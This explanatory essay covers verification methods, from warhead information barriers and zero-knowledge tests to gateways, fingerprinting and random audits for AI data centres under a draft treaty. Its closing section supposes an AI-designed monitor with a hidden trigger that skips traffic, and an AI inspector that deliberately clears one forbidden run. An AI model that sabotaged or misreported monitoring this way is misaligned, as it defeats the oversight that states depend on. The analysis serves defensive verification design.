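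Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a barrier without digital electronics. It consists of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. A neutron beam passes through the object, and the circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons in the first window and few in the second, so the ratio of the counts indicates how much of it is present. The ratio was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference is about six standard errors.

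Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to certify the parts, or how to check the detector and cables around the circuit. To guard against an altered unit, they suggest that the inspectors supply *n* copies and the owner takes apart all but two. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or about 0.5% for 20 copies, which is the chance that two altered copies are the two left intact. If one altered copy is enough to do harm, the chance that it is left intact is 2/*n*, or 10% for 20 copies.

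Over three decades, researchers went from ordinary PCs to a small modern chip, then to a 1970s processor and finally to single transistors. They dealt with distrust by making the device easier to understand, the opposite of accepting an opaque device because it passed tests. Even so, Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged. The lack of such a system is weaker evidence against mutual trust than it seems, because governments have never urgently needed a finished device. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

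### A test that never records the secret

In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed to avoid recording secret data in the first place. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They illustrate it with Alice, who has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number:

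1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets match in all nine pairs, those in the tenth probably match too.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags.

Bob might find 8,412 marbles in each bucket, but he can't tell how many came from the bags. If Alice had prepared one dishonest pair to hide a difference, Bob would have had only a one-in-ten chance of leaving that pair uncounted.

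Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a version for warheads. They shone neutrons through an object onto detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics. Suppose that with no object in the way, each detector would end up with *N* bubbles, and that behind a genuine warhead detector *i* would get only *R*ᵢ. The owner secretly exposes the detector beforehand until it has *N* − *R*ᵢ bubbles. If the inspected object lets through the same neutrons as the genuine warhead, the total is

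(*N* − *R*ᵢ) + *R*ᵢ = *N*

in every detector, apart from random variation. The inspectors could have predicted this result, so it tells them nothing about the warhead's design.

An owner could still prepare detectors to match a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which prepared set to use on a trusted reference warhead and which to use on the object under inspection. A single fake is then paired with the detectors prepared for it only half the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspectors' confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five, since a cheating owner would go undetected through five rounds with a probability of 1/32.

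The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes under a hood in place of warheads. Philippe and colleagues tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, with about 1,200 bubbles expected in each of seven detectors. They report that the method confirms when objects are practically identical and can detect significant differences. They used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, so the experiment supports the principle more than any finished inspection system.

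The method removes the need to trust an information barrier, because it records no secret for the barrier to protect. But Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in their review *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that inspectors then have to trust the reference warhead. If all the objects match one another, they could all be empty containers, so someone has to select a genuine warhead and guard it between inspections. A failed test also reveals part of the owner's secret preparation, so an innocent misalignment could leak design information.

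This supports the view that trust moves elsewhere, but the move may still have achieved something. Inspectors know how to seal and watch a warhead taken from a missile, but not how to prove that a modern chip has no hidden functions.

### Two designs for AI data centres

In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would rely on a processor that both states trust. This processor would sit next to each AI chip inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. It would monitor the chip's work and could stop the chip from taking part in a forbidden training run. Anyone could study the design, and the states could update the rules the processor enforces.

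Cankaya and colleagues avoid a shared processor because of the risk of altered chips. In their design each state trusts its own equipment and watches what the other's equipment does. Both need to trust only simple optical parts, mainly splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two paths without any electronics. Data leaving a data centre would go through these steps:

1. Cleaning: a unit called a warden overwrites parts of each packet's header that a sender could use for hidden messages. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
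2. Fingerprinting: the inspectors' processor computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of each group of packets.
3. Sending: the operator's own unit controls when the fingerprints go to the inspectors, so that their timing can't carry a message. Splitters give the operator a copy of the fingerprints to check. They also let the inspectors' processor confirm that the operator's unit passed the fingerprints on unchanged.
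4. Challenge: the inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
5. Re-computation: the facility reruns the declared job and checks that the result has the same fingerprint. The inspectors don't see the data.

Some header fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack a connection. If either side alone chose the values of these fields, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number, *a* or *b*, before either reveals its own, and the warden uses *a* ⊕ *b*. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

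The operator has to keep careful records to answer a challenge. Suppose each fingerprint covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and two answers from an AI model have 120 and 70 tokens. The first fingerprint then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the facility needs both prompts to reproduce that fingerprint. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would store at most 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

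The number of tokens in each fingerprinted group also affects secrecy. If each fingerprint covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the inspectors could compute the fingerprint of every token in the model's vocabulary, perhaps 200,000 in all, and read the operator's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, and they recommend groups of ten or more. A specification that required correct fingerprints but set no minimum group size would therefore let inspectors read the traffic.

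Their design suits existing data centres because it needs no new AI chips. The processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues would take longer to introduce, but it could stop a forbidden run before it finished. Random audits find forbidden runs afterwards, so they rely more on deterrence.

### What a clean audit would mean

Since 0.999³²⁰⁰ is about 0.04, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records. Whether 0.1% is small enough depends on the limit the states are trying to enforce.

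The November 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. The data centre could finish such a run in about seven hours, or 0.08% of a year. If the false records also made up 0.08% of the year's total, 3,200 challenges would have about a 92% chance of catching one. A year of clean audits would therefore be decent but not conclusive evidence against a single forbidden run.

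That calculation favours the inspectors, because a hidden run might need far fewer false records. The gateway covers only traffic that enters or leaves the data centre, while chips in training mostly exchange data with one another. Cankaya and colleagues say the gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden run from getting out and does not directly prevent the run. Audits can rule out a hidden run indirectly if they show that the declared jobs left no chip time for it. To rule out a seven-hour run this way, the accounts would have to be accurate to better than 0.1%, even though chips break down and sit idle.

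The two states' recording device would also cover the cables between chips, so it could detect the run itself. It would have to handle much more traffic than the gateway does. Cankaya and colleagues leave the details of such monitoring to later work and see it as an additional layer.

They also found a large gap in the gateway itself. AI models can give slightly different outputs when they repeat a calculation, and a checker that tolerates these differences can miss information hidden in them. An estimated 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and the operator controls every output. Engineers can shrink the gap by making the calculations exactly repeatable, and DeepSeek,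 a Chinese AI company, published software in 2026 that does this for one of its large models.

### The components and what remains trusted

Cankaya and colleagues cover the rows of this table from the optical splitters to the retiming unit. The other rows come from the rest of the monitoring plan.

| Component | Job | What may stay opaque | What checks it | What is still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
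| Site register | Lists every site with enough chips to break the limit | Each state's intelligence methods | Chip sales records, inspections and intelligence | That no large site is missing |
| Guards and cameras | Keep all traffic on the monitored cables | Nothing | Joint patrols and surprise inspections | The guards, and their knowledge of the building |
| Optical splitters | Copy signals to both sides | Nothing | Laboratory examination of samples | That the samples are typical |
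| Random number exchange | Fills header fields that neither side may choose | Each side's generator, to the other side | Both sides commit before they reveal | Each side's own generator |
| Warden | Removes hidden messages from headers and timing | Its circuits | Both sides compare its output with the agreed values | The list of fields it has to clean |
| Fingerprint processor | Fingerprints all the traffic | Its circuits, to the operator | The operator recomputes the fingerprints | For the inspectors, that it misses nothing |
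| Retiming unit | Removes timing signals from the fingerprints | Its circuits, to the inspectors | The inspectors' processor compares fingerprints before and after | For the operator, that it removes every signal |
| Rerun facility | Repeats declared jobs and compares fingerprints | Its AI chips, if machines from separate suppliers agree | Repeated reruns | Its isolation, and the rules for judging a job |
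| Response procedure | Decides what a mismatch means and acts on it | Nothing | Both governments examine the evidence | That governments will act |

The components without opaque parts are the ones that people have to guard, examine or argue about. They also depend most on access and politics.

### Undeclared sites, guards and responses

The draft treaty would bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ operations, so a single site below the threshold poses little danger. A hundred such sites working together could finish in under three weeks if the connections between them were fast enough. The register therefore has to cover chips as well as large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail.

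Guards would need to know the monitored sites well. In an exercise in December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons facility. The British hosts put security first and withheld the building plans, and the inspectors could not work out how someone might divert material. They also could not develop a suitable strategy for inspecting containers whose construction the hosts refused to discuss. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that states should agree on procedures and exchange the necessary information well before a visit.

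Data centre operators may be just as reluctant to share their wiring plans. Yet the guards have to find any cable that bypasses the gateway and watch for signals sent by radio or through power lines. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else solves these problems.

Inspectors could not tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating or a fault. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from the failure rate in one of Meta's large training runs, that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If one honest challenge in 10,000 failed because of a fault, and inspectors made 3,200 challenges a year at each of 200 sites, they would see 64 false alarms a year. The agreement would soon collapse if the states treated every failed check as a violation, but if they routinely excused failed checks, an operator could pass off cheating as a fault.

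The states could agree in advance on a series of steps, such as rerunning the job, then examining the hardware, then interviewing staff. The steps would also need deadlines, since a forbidden run might take only hours and the finished model is easy to copy. Confirming a violation helps only if the other government responds. Marleau and colleagues add that a state might sometimes want to fail a test, for example as a threat.

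### How much of the technology exists

The design by Cankaya and colleagues is still conceptual. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect commercial hardware to close this gap. Other researchers have built wardens that work at the speed of such a link, and Germany's main stock exchange uses dozens of devices that copy and time-stamp network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

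The prospects for a complete system are less clear. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on hardware, much of which is still unbuilt or untested. The other three rely on people and could presumably start sooner. The draft treaty allows for immature technology by requiring operators to switch off chips wherever the available methods can't provide enough assurance.

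Governments have said little publicly about any of this, including how they would monitor the understanding on military AI that the US announced after Trump and Xi met in November 2026.

### If an AI system designed the devices

Cankaya and colleagues do not consider hardware designed by AI, so what follows is inference from how their design works.

The gateway doesn't seem to need a superhuman designer. By one estimate, a data centre with 100,000 chips sends out at most about 40 gigabytes, or 320 billion bits, a second. Twelve copies of a standard fingerprinting circuit could handle 410 billion bits a second and would use about 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. The engineers would understand the whole device. An AI designer might help more with the cables between AI chips, where the traffic is much heavier.

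If the states did install an opaque fingerprint processor, the cross-checks would protect them unequally. The operator recomputes the fingerprints and would notice if the processor were sending out secrets. But suppose the processor contains a hidden trigger that makes it skip some traffic. Only the operator could see the omission, and an operator who knows the trigger has no reason to report it. The random challenges wouldn't reveal the omission either.

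The inspectors would therefore need to run a second processor of their own on a copy of the same traffic. Its design would need to come from a separate source, so that the two processors are unlikely to share a trigger. A simple processor that engineers had designed themselves would be better still, even if several slow copies had to split the traffic.

An AI designer would create more risk in the processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues, because both states would rely on a single design. Kütt and Glaser trusted their old processor partly because its makers could not have known what it would be used for, but an AI system designing a treaty monitor would have that information. The states would need a proof that covers the whole specification and good evidence that the finished chips match the design.

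The rerun facility may be where the states are most tempted to use opaque AI. Comparing two fingerprints is simple, but someone also has to decide whether each declared job breaks the agreement, and there may be millions of jobs. An AI inspector could read far more of them than people can. But its work would be much harder to check than the fingerprint processor's, because nobody can calculate the correct answer for every job. People can examine any job it reports as a violation, subject to the rules that protect the operator's secrets, but if it clears a million jobs, they can recheck only a sample. A model could deliberately let one run through by misjudging only that run's records.
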